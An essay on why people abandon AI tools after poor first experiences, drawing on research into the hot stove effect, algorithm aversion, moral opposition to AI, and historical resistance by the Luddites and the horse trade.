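In Denrell's example, an option is worth zero on average, and everyone tries it twice. People whose first two results average above zero try it ten more times, and the others try it only once more. If someone's first two results averaged +1, the ten extra tries can be expected to bring their overall average down to about 0.17. If the first two averaged −1, the one extra try can be expected to bring it only to about −0.67. The bad start therefore leaves an error four times as large as an equally good start. If single results have a standard deviation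 of 1, people's final estimates average −0.14, and 59% of people finish below zero.

The bias fades as people gather more results, so an occasional user should come round in the end, though perhaps slowly.

Denrell also considered ideal reasoners, who allow for how weak the evidence from three tries is instead of taking a simple average. Under fairly standard assumptions, their beliefs are right on average, but more than half of them still end up too low, balanced by a smaller number whose beliefs are much too high. An opinion poll that counts how many people underrate a tool could therefore find a majority, even if everyone reasons perfectly.

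By the same proof, people who test something more after bad results than after good ones will tend to overrate it. For example, a manager who has already paid for an AI system may keep testing it until something works, then stop and end up overrating it.

### Good beans and bad beans

Psychologists watched this kind of mistake develop in a computer game called BeanFest. In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004), Fazio, Eiser and Shook had 88 students play the game, which was set on an imaginary planet where the only food was beans. The beans differed in shape and number of speckles. Some kinds gave 10 units of energy, while others took 10 away. Students saw each of 36 beans three times and chose whether to eat it, and they learned what a bean did only if they ate it. They lost one unit per turn, so they couldn't refuse everything, and they earned five cents for each unit they had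 left.

Afterwards, the students sorted beans into good and bad without any feedback. They were right about 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones, where guessing would give 50%. They had mistaken some good beans for bad and stopped eating them, so they never learned that those beans were good.

Another possible explanation is that people remember losses better than gains. Fazio and colleagues tested this with 208 students, telling about half of them what effect each bean would have had even when they chose not to eat it. If losses were more memorable, these students should still have learned the bad beans better than the good ones, but they learned both equally well. Only the students who had to eat a bean to find out its effect learned the bad beans better. The results were the same whether the goal of the game was to win points or to avoid losing them.

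#### New beans that look like old ones

The students also judged beans they had never seen. When a new bean looked no more like a good bean than a bad one, students in the first experiment called it bad about 61% of the time. Full feedback did not remove this tendency. Even students who had learned the good and bad beans equally well more readily called a new bean bad for resembling a bad one than good for resembling a good one.

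A new AI model usually has the same name and the same empty text box as the model that disappointed someone two years earlier. Seeing the improved results firsthand might correct that person's view of the old product but leave them just as skeptical of the next one.

In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015), 101 people played a related game in which they collected honey from hives of cartoon bees. The bees stung only if they had two particular features together, such as stripes and double wings. Each kind of bee always gave the same result, so luck played no part. Some players learned nothing about the hives they avoided. In a later test, they made the right choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for players who had learned about every hive. The first group tended to judge bees by one feature alone, for instance by avoiding all striped bees,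 and so missed many harmless ones.

People could easily make this mistake with AI. If a chatbot invents references only when it cannot search the web, someone who asks for references with web search turned off may conclude that chatbots can't be trusted with references at all. They will then avoid asking for references even with search turned on, so they won't find out that the chatbot doesn't invent them in that case.

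#### A bad reputation

Many people hear that AI is useless before they use it. In the last BeanFest experiment, 75 students read a note, supposedly from a successful earlier player, about round beans with few speckles. Some notes called these beans good and others called them bad, and each kind of note was true for some students and false for others.

Students who had wrongly heard that the beans were good ate them, lost energy, and by the fourth encounter avoided them as often as students who had received an accurate warning. Most of those who had wrongly heard that the beans were bad avoided them and still thought they were bad at the end. If AI is like this, people who try it will stop believing exaggerated praise, but a false bad reputation can last indefinitely. However, the students had to believe the tip. In an earlier version, a milder tip had no overall effect, and the pattern appeared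 only among the roughly half of the students who acted on it.

#### How far the games carry over

Psychologists disagree about how easy it is to produce the hot stove effect. Denrell describes the experimental support as good, but Rich and Gureckis write that the simplest version, with a single unpredictable option, has been "surprisingly difficult to produce in laboratory settings". Their own results suggest a reason. In the early rounds, players who could learn only by visiting a hive visited more hives than the others did, presumably because they wanted the information. They knew that they had 64 turns and could see how many were left, so learning early would help them later. Someone casually trying a chatbot has no such plan and can simply stop, so the games may understate how often people give up for good. On the other hand, a person who has given up on AI will keep hearing about it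 from colleagues, which may prompt another try, and the games have no equivalent.

### Less patience with machines

The hot stove effect applies to bad results of any kind, but some psychologists think people judge machines more harshly than they judge humans. They call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human's judgment to an algorithm's, even when the algorithm is more accurate, and especially after seeing it err.

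*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people could earn money from accurate forecasts. In three of them, participants used business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Most participants first saw practice forecasts made by a statistical model, a person or both, along with the true answers. They then chose whether the model or a person would make the forecasts that determined their bonus. The person was usually the participant, but in one study it was somebody else.

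The model made better forecasts than people in every study, but participants who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not. The 741 participants who saw both the model's and a person's forecasts were among the least likely to bet on the model, although 83% of them had seen it do better. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a person's larger mistakes lowered confidence in the person in only one.

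Part of this loss of confidence was reasonable, because participants had heard that "thoughtful analysts" had built a sophisticated model, and in the first study it missed by 23 percentiles on average. But people missed by 27, so the model was still the better choice. In the airline task, people's errors were almost twice the model's, yet seeing the model perform still made participants less willing to use it.

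Many participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments could compare the algorithm's forecasts directly with a human's, a comparison that disappointed chatbot users lack. Algorithm aversion could make people quit sooner, and the hot stove effect could then keep them from coming back. The researchers did not track how long the aversion lasted.

#### People who start out trusting the machine

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found instead that people preferred advice from an algorithm. In one of their six experiments, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. People moved 45% of the way towards it when they thought it came from an algorithm, but only 30% when they thought it came from other people. Logg and colleagues also asked other researchers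 to predict the result of a similar experiment, and those researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in Dietvorst's studies who had seen no forecasts also chose the model more often than a person. People seem to trust an algorithm until they see it make mistakes. The preference for algorithms was weaker when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among national security professionals, who gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did and were less accurate as a result.

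This doesn't fit well with the five-step explanation, which starts with people who dislike or doubt AI. Many of these participants at first trusted the machine more than they trusted other people, and lost that trust when it turned out to be imperfect. Someone who tried ChatGPT with high hopes and gave up in disgust may now judge it the same way as someone who despised it from the start.

The kind of mistake may matter more than whether a person or an algorithm makes it. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments on blatant mistakes, which even people with little expertise can confidently recognize. These mistakes put people off more than equally large errors that were harder to spot. In two of the experiments, one of them with a language model on a reasoning task, people avoided a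 person who made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that made it. That would mean the double standard is smaller than Dietvorst and colleagues thought.

A blatant mistake is usually good evidence that a person can't do harder work. An accountant who can't add, for example, probably can't do taxes either. Such a mistake is weaker evidence about a chatbot, which may fail at something a child could do and then succeed at something much harder. People who judge a chatbot by its blatant mistakes are relying on what they have rightly learned about people, which applies poorly to AI.

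#### Averages across many studies

The 2025 meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* measured how much people's reactions to AI depend on the task. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations for impersonal tasks where they thought it was more capable than humans, and preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations for all other tasks.

The most recent meta-analysis, by Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026), pooled 468 results from 82,751 participants. It covers companies that replaced people with AI and companies that added AI where there had been none. Customers responded less favorably to AI on average, which the team attributes to a form of prejudice. But the reaction was smaller in more realistic experiments, according to *Not all AI is created equal*, and judgments of AI's competence have lately come close to neutral. A deep prejudice should not fade so quickly. These averages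 also mostly compare AI with humans in general, so they are weak evidence about people who have just watched a chatbot fail.

### What is known about people who stop

Surveys rarely identify people who tried AI and gave it up. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) explains in a footnote that before 2026, Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot. Anyone who had tried one once therefore counted as a user, even if they had since stopped. The newer question counts people who stopped as non-users. Asking both questions in one survey would show how many people have stopped.

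A canceled subscription is poor evidence that someone has rejected AI. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) reports that Harvard researchers used card data on 174 million consumers and found that the largest providers kept fewer than half of their subscribers for a year. Many of those who left may have moved to a rival or to a free version.

TechRadar's *Has the AI novelty worn off?* reports a survey of 1,008 people in which heavy daily use had fallen by 31% in a year. People's reasons for avoiding AI included privacy, preferring to deal with humans and fear of becoming dependent. These reasons are unrelated to the quality of the answers, and someone who fears depending on AI has more reason to stay away as it improves. Overall use was still growing, and roughly a quarter of American adults now use chatbots daily, according to Pew Research Center, so some people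 may be cutting back while others are just starting.

*Psychological Mechanisms of Generative AI Discontinuance Intention among Chinese K-12 Teachers* (Du, Chen and He, 2026) surveyed 256 schoolteachers who had used generative AI in their teaching. Anxiety about AI was the strongest predictor of wanting to stop. The wish to stop was 0.46 standard deviations stronger for each standard deviation of anxiety, with satisfaction held constant, and 0.32 weaker for each standard deviation of satisfaction, with anxiety held constant. Teachers tended to be more anxious if they believed that AI gives inaccurate information (0.34), that its workings are obscure (0.25) or that it threatens privacy (0.21).

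This gives some indirect support to the idea that bad answers drive people away. Du and colleagues counted teachers as believing AI was inaccurate if they agreed with statements such as that it "sometimes produces inaccurate teaching information". AI does sometimes do this, so agreement might show only that a teacher checks the answers. They also identified a combination of conditions that went with a strong wish to stop using AI even where concern about inaccuracy was low. These teachers were anxious and dissatisfied, found AI hard to understand and didn't think it very capable.

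Du and colleagues surveyed the teachers only once, so they can't rule out that some had already decided to stop using AI and reported more anxiety to explain the decision. The scale for wanting to stop also included wanting to use AI less. Most importantly, the survey measured intentions, which averaged close to the midpoint of the scale, and nobody knows how many of the teachers stopped.

*Examining discontinuance of AI-mediated informal digital learning of English* (2026) describes a common theory of why people stop using a tool. They compare it with what they expected, and if it falls short, they are dissatisfied and more likely to quit. University students who use AI to practice English in their own time can quit unnoticed because no teacher or exam requires them to continue.

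On this theory, high expectations make people more likely to give up, because a student who was promised a perfect tutor will be more disappointed by a mediocre one than a student who expected nothing. By contrast, the five-step explanation predicts that doubters will quit sooner. Both could be true, since a doubter may need less evidence to feel confirmed, while a believer will be more disappointed by the same result. Advertising that persuades more people to try AI could also increase the number who give it up.

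### When quitting is the best policy

Quitting after a bad first experience is often sensible, because every further try takes time and some tools really are bad. Denrell acknowledges, in discussing his own result, that it would be foolish to keep sampling an option that has already done much worse than the alternatives. Denrell and March add that any protection against giving up too soon also makes people persist with things that will never be any good.

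A false belief may also do very little harm. In the beekeeping game, players without full feedback understood the bees less well but did not earn significantly less than the others. Eiser, Shook and Fazio (2007) observe in *Attitude learning through exploration* that once BeanFest players have found enough good beans, they can survive by eating only those. A lawyer who already works well without a chatbot may be wrong about what it can do and lose almost nothing.

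Suppose a person has tried a tool, seen it fail and now thinks there is a 10% chance that it would be useful to them. If it were, it would save them 20 hours over the next year. A second trial long enough to settle the question would take three hours. The expected gain is 10% of 20 hours, or two hours, which is less time than the trial would take. They should quit, even though one in ten people in their position will be giving up something useful. A second trial becomes worthwhile only when the chance reaches 15%.

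### Why the verdict goes out of date

That calculation assumes that the tool stays the same. If it improves, the old failure is evidence about an earlier version, and the chance that the tool is now useful rises even though the person has learned nothing new. The table shows how this chance grows over time for different yearly probabilities that a useless tool becomes useful to this person.

| Yearly chance of becoming useful | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | When a second trial is worth it |
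|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | Never |
| 2% | 10% | 12% | 14% | 15% | After almost 3 years |
| 20% | 10% | 28% | 42% | 54% | After about 3 months |

The first row might describe a kettle, and the last row a chatbot whose maker replaces the model every few months. After the same bad experience with each, a person should never try the kettle again but should retry the chatbot within a year. Waiting a little longer may make sense if a better version is coming, but the person should still try the chatbot again.

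The figures are invented, and nobody knows the true yearly chance for a given person's work. It has probably been far higher than 20% for someone who wants help with software, and may be close to zero for someone whose job is to comfort the dying. The table leaves out people who object to AI on moral grounds.

In the simple version of the hot stove effect, people end up wrong because they were unlucky. When a tool improves, even people who judged it correctly end up wrong if they stay away. Unlike regular users, people who have left don't notice when the tool gets better or worse. Since AI has mostly improved, their errors are nearly all underestimates.

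Someone who quit using AI after trying it in 2023 can always truthfully say that it wasn't worth their time then. But if they also concluded from that trial that "AI is useless", they need new evidence to keep saying so, because the claim covers AI in general, including tools released since.

### What brings people back

People experiment more when failure does little harm. In one version of the game BeanFest, good beans gave 10 points and bad ones took away two. In another, good beans gave two points and bad ones took away 10. Students tried 73% of the beans in the first version and 63% in the second, and those who tried more had a smaller gap between their knowledge of good and bad beans. For AI, this suggests starting again with tasks where a bad answer is harmless and easy to spot, such as finding a forgotten word, rather than with a report due that afternoon.

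Telling people to be more adventurous works less well. Eiser and colleagues gave 90 students a note advising them either to eat or not to eat when in doubt. Those advised to eat tried 73% of the beans in the first round and the others 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between good and bad beans disappeared among the students who most closely followed the advice to eat, but a note wasn't enough to persuade most students.

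The students' opinions of their own play help explain why. They rated their strategy lower the more bad beans they had eaten, but eating more good beans did not raise their rating. Those who closely followed the cautious advice thought they had played well. Someone who has given up on AI is similarly comfortable, because they don't see the hours it might have saved them, while a colleague who keeps experimenting remembers the time they wasted.

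Other people's results can partly replace a second trial, as the full feedback did in BeanFest. The best evidence would come from a colleague who does the same job and shows the failures too. A company's demonstration is much less useful, since the company picks the examples that worked.

Control over the result also helps. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by Dietvorst and the same colleagues, found that people were more willing to rely on an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Chatbot users already have this control when they ask for a draft, because they can change every word, but they have less when an agent carries out a long task alone. Across 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion, *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) found an average effect of 0.23, which is real but small. Such remedies might persuade people who were already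 wavering, but would not change most other people's minds.

A new version may prompt people to try again if they can tell that it is new. Rich and Gureckis suggest that making options more distinctive would stop people from grouping them together. AI companies often do the reverse by releasing a new model under an old name. The ChatGPT users in Zhu and colleagues' data began experimenting again when they got GPT-4, but people who had already stopped using ChatGPT had no occasion to notice the new model.

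Many people will encounter AI again without choosing to. By Denrell's reasoning, these encounters should slowly correct an unfair judgment if they are typical of what AI can do. But someone whose only contact with AI is a customer-service bot that can't understand a refund request will keep gathering evidence, nearly all of it about one of the weakest uses of the technology.

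## Moral opposition and the judgement that AI is useless

Deciding when to retry a tool makes sense only for people who would use it if it worked. People who think it wrong to use AI have no reason to retry it when it improves, and they can refuse it without thinking it useless. Their disapproval might still lead them to underrate what AI can do. If so, the five-step explanation could apply even to people whose first objection was not about quality.

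### Conviction, dislike and the weighing of harms

A moral conviction is a view based on a person's deep beliefs about right and wrong. People usually apply such views to everybody, which distinguishes these convictions from even a very strong dislike. Someone can hate computer-made pictures without thinking that a neighbor who enjoys them is doing wrong.

People can also oppose AI because they think its harms outweigh its benefits. Someone who objects to image generators only because of the electricity they use should drop the objection if electricity becomes clean and plentiful. An illustrator who thinks it wrong to train a program on artists' work without their consent probably won't care how clean the electricity is or how good the pictures are. If the illustrator says this view would stay the same whatever the benefits or harms turned out to be, psychologists call it consequence insensitivity.

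The usual way of measuring moral opposition comes from research on genetically modified food. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, found that 64% of Americans in a representative survey opposed genetic modification, and 71% of these opponents wanted a ban whatever the risks and benefits. Psychologists also look for quantity insensitivity (thinking a little of something is just as wrong as a lot of it) and universalism (thinking it is wrong even in a country where everyone accepts it).

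A person can have a moral conviction and still be sensitive to consequences. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, measured principled opposition to autonomous weapons partly by asking people whether using them is "morally unacceptable". Someone could agree because they expect the weapons to kill civilians by mistake, then change their mind if the weapons turned out to kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

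### Headlines, surveys and a grading task

Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist at New York University, and her colleagues applied this approach to AI in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the first of four studies, they analyzed the moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI used about as much moral language as headlines about genetically modified organisms and vaccines, and the amount surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. However, headlines show how journalists write about AI, and their readers may think differently.

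The next three studies (2a, 2b and 3) surveyed representative samples of Americans. A minority opposed each application of AI, from 6% for the most accepted to 44% for the least popular. Most of these opponents showed consequence insensitivity, quantity insensitivity and universalism. If "most" means more than half for each application, 22% to 44% of Americans absolutely opposed the least popular application, and 3% to 6% absolutely opposed the most accepted. By comparison, 45% of Americans absolutely opposed genetically modified food in 2016. The public therefore seems to moralize AI less than the headlines suggest.

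According to an early version of the paper, most opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits, but this was not true of the fourth application, apparently chatbots. Absolute opposition may therefore be less common than the overall result implies for chatbots, which are the tools that people most often try briefly and dismiss.

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also found that a single underlying factor best explained people's moral attitudes to the different applications. Someone who objected to AI art, for example, tended to object to AI legal advice too. The team takes this as a sign of a general moral feeling about AI, since separate judgments about copyright and legal errors needn't go together. But a general practical belief could produce the same pattern, because someone who thinks all these systems are unreliable, or who distrusts the companies behind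 them, would also give similar answers about each application.

When the team asked people why they opposed AI, those who moralized it typically gave practical reasons. They may have reacted morally first and looked for respectable reasons afterwards, which would fit Kunda's theory of motivated reasoning. They may also have thought AI wrong because of its practical harms, in which case the reasons they gave were their real ones. Or they may have chosen reasons they expected a stranger to accept. The explanations alone don't show which is right.

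In the last study, 75 and 573 days after the original surveys, the researchers gave participants from Studies 2b and 3 a grading task in which they could use AI and would benefit from doing so. For each standard deviation higher that participants had scored on moralization, they used AI 42% less.

People had stated their moral views months before the task, so they can't have made them up to excuse their choices in it. The correlation also held across a period in which AI changed a great deal, which suggests that these attitudes last. But the correlation doesn't show that the moral views caused people to avoid AI. Someone who expects AI to grade badly, or who has hardly ever used it, could both oppose it in a survey and choose not to use it for grading.

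The result also does not show that the people who avoided AI thought it useless. Someone who refuses on principle will give up a benefit they know exists, which is fairly good evidence that they are sincere. To learn whether moral objectors also underrated the tool, the researchers would have to ask everyone beforehand how accurate they expected its grades to be, then compare those guesses with its actual accuracy.

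### What makes a use of AI acceptable

People object to some uses of AI much more than others. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 589 Americans about 100 applications. Each person saw 12 of them, marked whether each was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

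The five qualities together predicted 91.4% of the differences in acceptability between applications, while risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. Risks and benefits therefore don't seem to fully explain why people object to dishonesty and unnaturalness. Benefit was the strongest predictor for personal uses, but unnaturalness and dishonesty mattered more for uses by organizations.

These figures describe averages for each application, which are far easier to predict than one person's opinion. The same people rated both the qualities and the acceptability, so someone who found an application unacceptable may have ticked "dishonest" to match. When Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the perceptions of people who accepted an application and people who rejected it, the five qualities predicted only 46.6% of the differences.

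In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people whether companies should develop various AI systems, why, and what would change their minds. An AI model sorted the answers into cost-benefit reasoning, which is based on outcomes, and rule-based reasoning, which treats an act as right or wrong in itself. Cost-benefit reasoning appeared in over 90% of the answers about an IT support specialist and a nutrition planner. Rule-based reasoning was most common in answers about an AI elementary school teacher (30%) and an AI lawyer (22%).

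With other features of the answers held constant, people who used rule-based reasoning were about 24 percentage points less likely to favor developing the system, and they were more confident in their judgment. However, Mun and colleagues give "human interaction is better" as an example of a rule, and that could just as well be a claim about quality. A parent who says a machine can't care about a seven-year-old is objecting on moral grounds and also saying the machine can't do the whole job.

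A third survey suggests that AI's performance matters a great deal for most jobs. Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults about a sample of 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Participants judged each job twice, once with AI as it was and once imagining that AI did the job better and more cheaply than people. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%. Even much better AI made no difference for a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists.

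This is compatible with the moralization studies, because Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues looked for absolutism among opponents, while Friis and Riley measured support among everyone. Most of the public can care mainly about performance while a minority oppose AI however well it performs.

### Would nothing change their minds?

Mun and colleagues also found evidence that absolute opposition is rare. Almost everyone named some condition that would change their mind, most often how well the system worked. They report that "0.02%" of answers named no such condition, but that would be less than one of the roughly 985 answers, so the figure is presumably 2%, or about 20 answers. About 280 of the 985 judgments were against developing the system, so even if all 20 answers came from opponents, only about 7% of opponents' answers lacked a condition.

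Differences in question format probably explain much of the gap between 7% and "most". Mun and colleagues had people complete a sentence about what would reverse their judgment, which pushes them to think of something, even if they consider it impossible. The usual test of consequence insensitivity only requires people to agree with a strong statement, which takes little thought, like ticking a box on a list of reasons. The true share of opponents whom no benefit would move is probably in between.

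Psychologists had already argued over this about genetically modified food. *No Absolutism Here* (2016) reanalyzes Scott and colleagues' data and finds that perceived harm explained 30 times as much of the variation in the moral judgments of "absolutists" as disgust did. On this view, people who say they would want a ban even if there were no risk are answering a hypothetical question whose premise they don't believe, and their actual opposition still depends on thinking the food is dangerous.

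The correlation could also arise because people who condemn a food come to believe that it is dangerous. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019) later reported in *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* that opposition did respond to counterarguments, specifically moral ones. "Nothing would change my mind" may therefore mean that no practical benefit would. For example, an illustrator who objects to AI art might accept a model if its maker had paid every artist in its training data, even if better-drawn hands would not persuade them.

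*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment registered by Chan and Kurtis (2026), should give a better idea of how firm such views are. They planned to ask about 1,500 Americans how much better an AI weapon or judge would have to perform, from 1% to 100%, before they would accept it. Participants can also give up some or all of their bonus to change a $100 donation to a group that campaigns on the issue. Few people should be willing to give up money for an absolute statement if they merely like how it sounds.

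### From "AI is wrong" to "AI does not work"

A person could go from moral disapproval to a low opinion of the tool like this:

1. Using AI is wrong.
2. Other people say that AI does a lot of good.
3. It is uncomfortable to think that something wrong does a lot of good.
4. The discomfort goes away if AI does little good after all.
5. So AI does little good, and probably doesn't even work.

An act can be wrong and still effective, so moral objections to AI don't logically imply that it is useless, but there is some evidence that people reason this way. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, found that the more immoral people thought an act was in itself, the less likely they thought it was to bring benefits. This held for invented dilemmas and for real disputes, including those over capital punishment and embryonic stem cell research. The link was stronger among people with more moral conviction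 and among those who thought they knew more about the subject.

Such correlations could arise because people condemn what they think doesn't work. But in a further study by Liu and Ditto, reading essays about whether capital punishment is right or wrong in itself changed people's beliefs about its benefits and drawbacks. In *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto argue that people often merge what is morally good with what is practically good, which spares them a difficult choice. In *What Is Right Is Right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto call the next stage "factualization", in which people build factual-sounding justifications for a moral view.

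People may not see this as a fault. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, by Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo, reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate reasons to believe something the evidence didn't support, such as a friend's innocence. Someone who feels they owe it to exploited artists to think badly of image generators might defend that belief openly.

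#### The evidence about AI

The evidence on AI is more limited. Eriksson and colleagues compared how people who accepted an AI application and people who rejected it judged its qualities. The two groups largely agreed on which applications were risky (a correlation of .69) and fairly well on which were dishonest (.59), but hardly at all on which were beneficial (.20). This pattern would be expected if disapproval lowered people's estimates of AI's benefits, but also if people approved of the applications they saw as beneficial.

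The same survey has clear examples of people judging moral acceptability separately from benefit. Participants almost universally condemned a company for deliberately training an AI on false data to get biased results, rating this 1.50 out of 7 for acceptability, but 45% said it would benefit someone.

Among the Polish students Sikorski and colleagues surveyed, those who had moral objections to AI often also doubted its usefulness. The survey's four-item scale combines both beliefs, and its reported reliability implies an average correlation of about .5 between items. A combined score can't show whether one belief affects the other.

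Another weak point is the move from "does little good" to "doesn't work", because many moral objections to AI assume that it works. A teacher who thinks it wrong for students to hand in ChatGPT's essays is worried because the essays are good enough to pass. Similarly, campaigners against autonomous weapons don't base their objection on the weapons missing their targets.

Some moral judgments are also fair evidence about a tool. If a company has lied about where it got its training data, a careful person will trust its claims about accuracy less. But the company's dishonesty is no reason to discount an independent test or one's own results.

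In a simple, direct experiment, researchers could tell a random half of the participants that an AI company had drained a town's wells to cool its computers, which has no bearing on how well its chatbot answers questions. All the participants would then see the same sample of the chatbot's answers and guess how many of a hundred questions it would get right, with a reward for accurate guesses. If those told about the wells guessed lower, disapproval would be distorting their view of the tool.

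### Refusing a tool that works

Many people who think AI is wrong don't conclude that it is useless, even if some do. A vegetarian can know that meat is nourishing. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, a scientist who refused to use AI because of its social and environmental damage still accepted that it would save time. Molly White came to think the tools were useful without changing her mind about the harm.

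A bias is a systematic error in how someone forms beliefs, but a person can have accurate beliefs about what a tool does and still choose not to use it. People who would refuse to own a slave whatever the economic benefits are insensitive to consequences in the psychologists' sense, yet hardly anyone would call them biased. People who reject a tool on moral grounds may be morally mistaken, but evidence about how well the tool performs won't show that.

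It also makes little sense to ask such a person to give AI a fair trial. Testing a chatbot can show whether it summarizes reports well, but not whether its maker should have paid the authors whose work it learned from. Someone who cares only about that question isn't being careless by declining the test, and a better model wouldn't weaken their reason for declining.

*No, psychologists haven't shown that GMO opponents don't care about evidence* (2016), a reply to Scott and colleagues, adds that people who dismiss benefits and risks may still care about other facts. They may object that a few large companies get most of the benefits while the public bears the risks, or that industry controls the decisions. A larger total benefit wouldn't answer either complaint, so these people might well agree to a ban "no matter how great the benefits". But evidence that the gains were fairly shared, or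 that voters had a real say, could change their minds. Similar complaints about AI are common.

The reply also points out that Scott and colleagues looked for absolutism only among opponents. Some supporters of a technology may be just as absolutist. Someone who would want AI companies to press ahead whatever the harm is also insensitive to consequences, and asking only opponents about this will make it look as though they alone ignore evidence.

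Someone who refuses to use an AI tool because its makers "stole the data" doesn't need to try it first. If they add that it "can't write a decent paragraph anyway", they are making a factual claim that their moral objection doesn't support. Testing that claim means trying the tool, which their good reason for refusing makes them less likely to do. An objector can therefore be right to refuse a tool and still have a badly outdated view of what it can do.

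### The researchers' own disagreement

The moralization researchers don't fully agree on whether absolute opposition to AI is reasonable. Michael Inzlicht, a co-author who supervised Oldemburgo de Mello's doctorate, thinks that people should moralize as little as possible and stay open to evidence about good and harm when they do. He worries that rigid rules can easily lead people astray, and cites the conviction, common in many countries, that homosexuality is an abomination. In his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), he complains about people who hold strong opinions about AI and sometimes refuse to examine them.

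But rigid rules have also protected people. A ban on torture would protect few prisoners if it gave way whenever someone claimed a large enough benefit. Kovacheff, Schwartz and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Problem with Morality* that morality gets people to put their own interests aside for the good of the group. Refusing to use a convenient tool because of what it does to strangers is at least an attempt at this.

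In a second essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that absolute opposition to AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given what people know about AI and about how moralizing works. By Inzlicht's account, she criticizes his position too. She doesn't want critics to give up their moral views, and compares these critics to people with strong political commitments, who often know the most about politics. She worries that they will leave the discussion or weaken their case with false claims. AI companies have money and lobbyists and their critics have little power, so companies can easily dismiss an objection with a factual mistake.

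## Jobs, status and group loyalty

An illustrator who thinks image generators are wrong may also be losing commissions to them. Psychologists mostly explain rejection by what a person expects, wants or believes. Sociologists and historians start with the person's job, what they could lose, and what the people around them would think if they used the tool. On this account, someone can reject AI because it is bad for people like them, without making any error of reasoning.

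### Opponents who knew the machines

People often call anyone who avoids new technology a Luddite. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817. Smithsonian magazine's *What the Luddites Really Fought Against* points out that many of them operated machines for a living. One of their main targets, the stocking frame, was already more than 200 years old.

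*Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) describes how Nottinghamshire knitters objected to two of their employers' practices. Employers were using wide frames to make cheap material, which they cut up and sewed into stockings instead of knitting each stocking in one piece, and they were hiring people who had not finished the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. Both practices drove down wages at a time when war had cut off foreign markets and food was expensive. Before anyone smashed a frame, knitters broke into workshops and disabled the wide frames by removing small wires. In Yorkshire, the most active Luddites were croppers, who trimmed woolen cloth with shears weighing 40 or 50 pounds. They attacked shearing frames, which let less skilled workers do the same job.

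The Luddites complained that these machines made inferior goods, not that they were useless. Binfield agrees that shearing frames could not match the quality of hand-cropped cloth. But the machines were useful to their owners, and the Luddites had reason to fear them for that reason, since a machine that makes worse cloth can still ruin a cropper if the cloth is cheap enough to sell.

In its campaign against the tractor, the horse trade came closer to calling the machine useless. The campaign is one of the cases in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (Juma, 2016), a history of 600 years of such disputes. Calestous Juma, a Harvard professor, told Spooner in *When people become innovation’s greatest threats* that people resist loss, whether of income, identity, worldview or power. He argued that they don't oppose technologies because they are new or because they fail to understand them.

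Juma writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why do people resist new technologies?* (2016) that early tractors had little advantage over horses, and that some opponents joked they would be slightly more valuable if they could reproduce. Their criticism was fair at first, because the gasoline tractors of the 1900s were huge machines that could plow but could not cultivate a field of growing crops, according to Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001). The Farmall, the first tractor that could work between rows of crops, went on sale in 1924, and improvements such as better air filters and rubber tires followed.

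The Horse Association of America, a lobby for the horse trade, kept arguing for horses through these changes. During the Depression, its secretary, Wayne Dinsmore, toured Illinois and Iowa and counted 18 horses at work in the fields for every tractor. He announced that the horse was once more the main source of power on Midwestern farms, Time reported. Both sides could cite the US Department of Agriculture. *Horse v. Tractor*, an old newspaper report, said the department's surveys had found horses cheaper for most pulling work. According to History Nebraska's *Tractor vs. Horses*, a 1932 Farmall brochure cited a department bulletin to claim that the tractor plowed at less than half the cost of horses.

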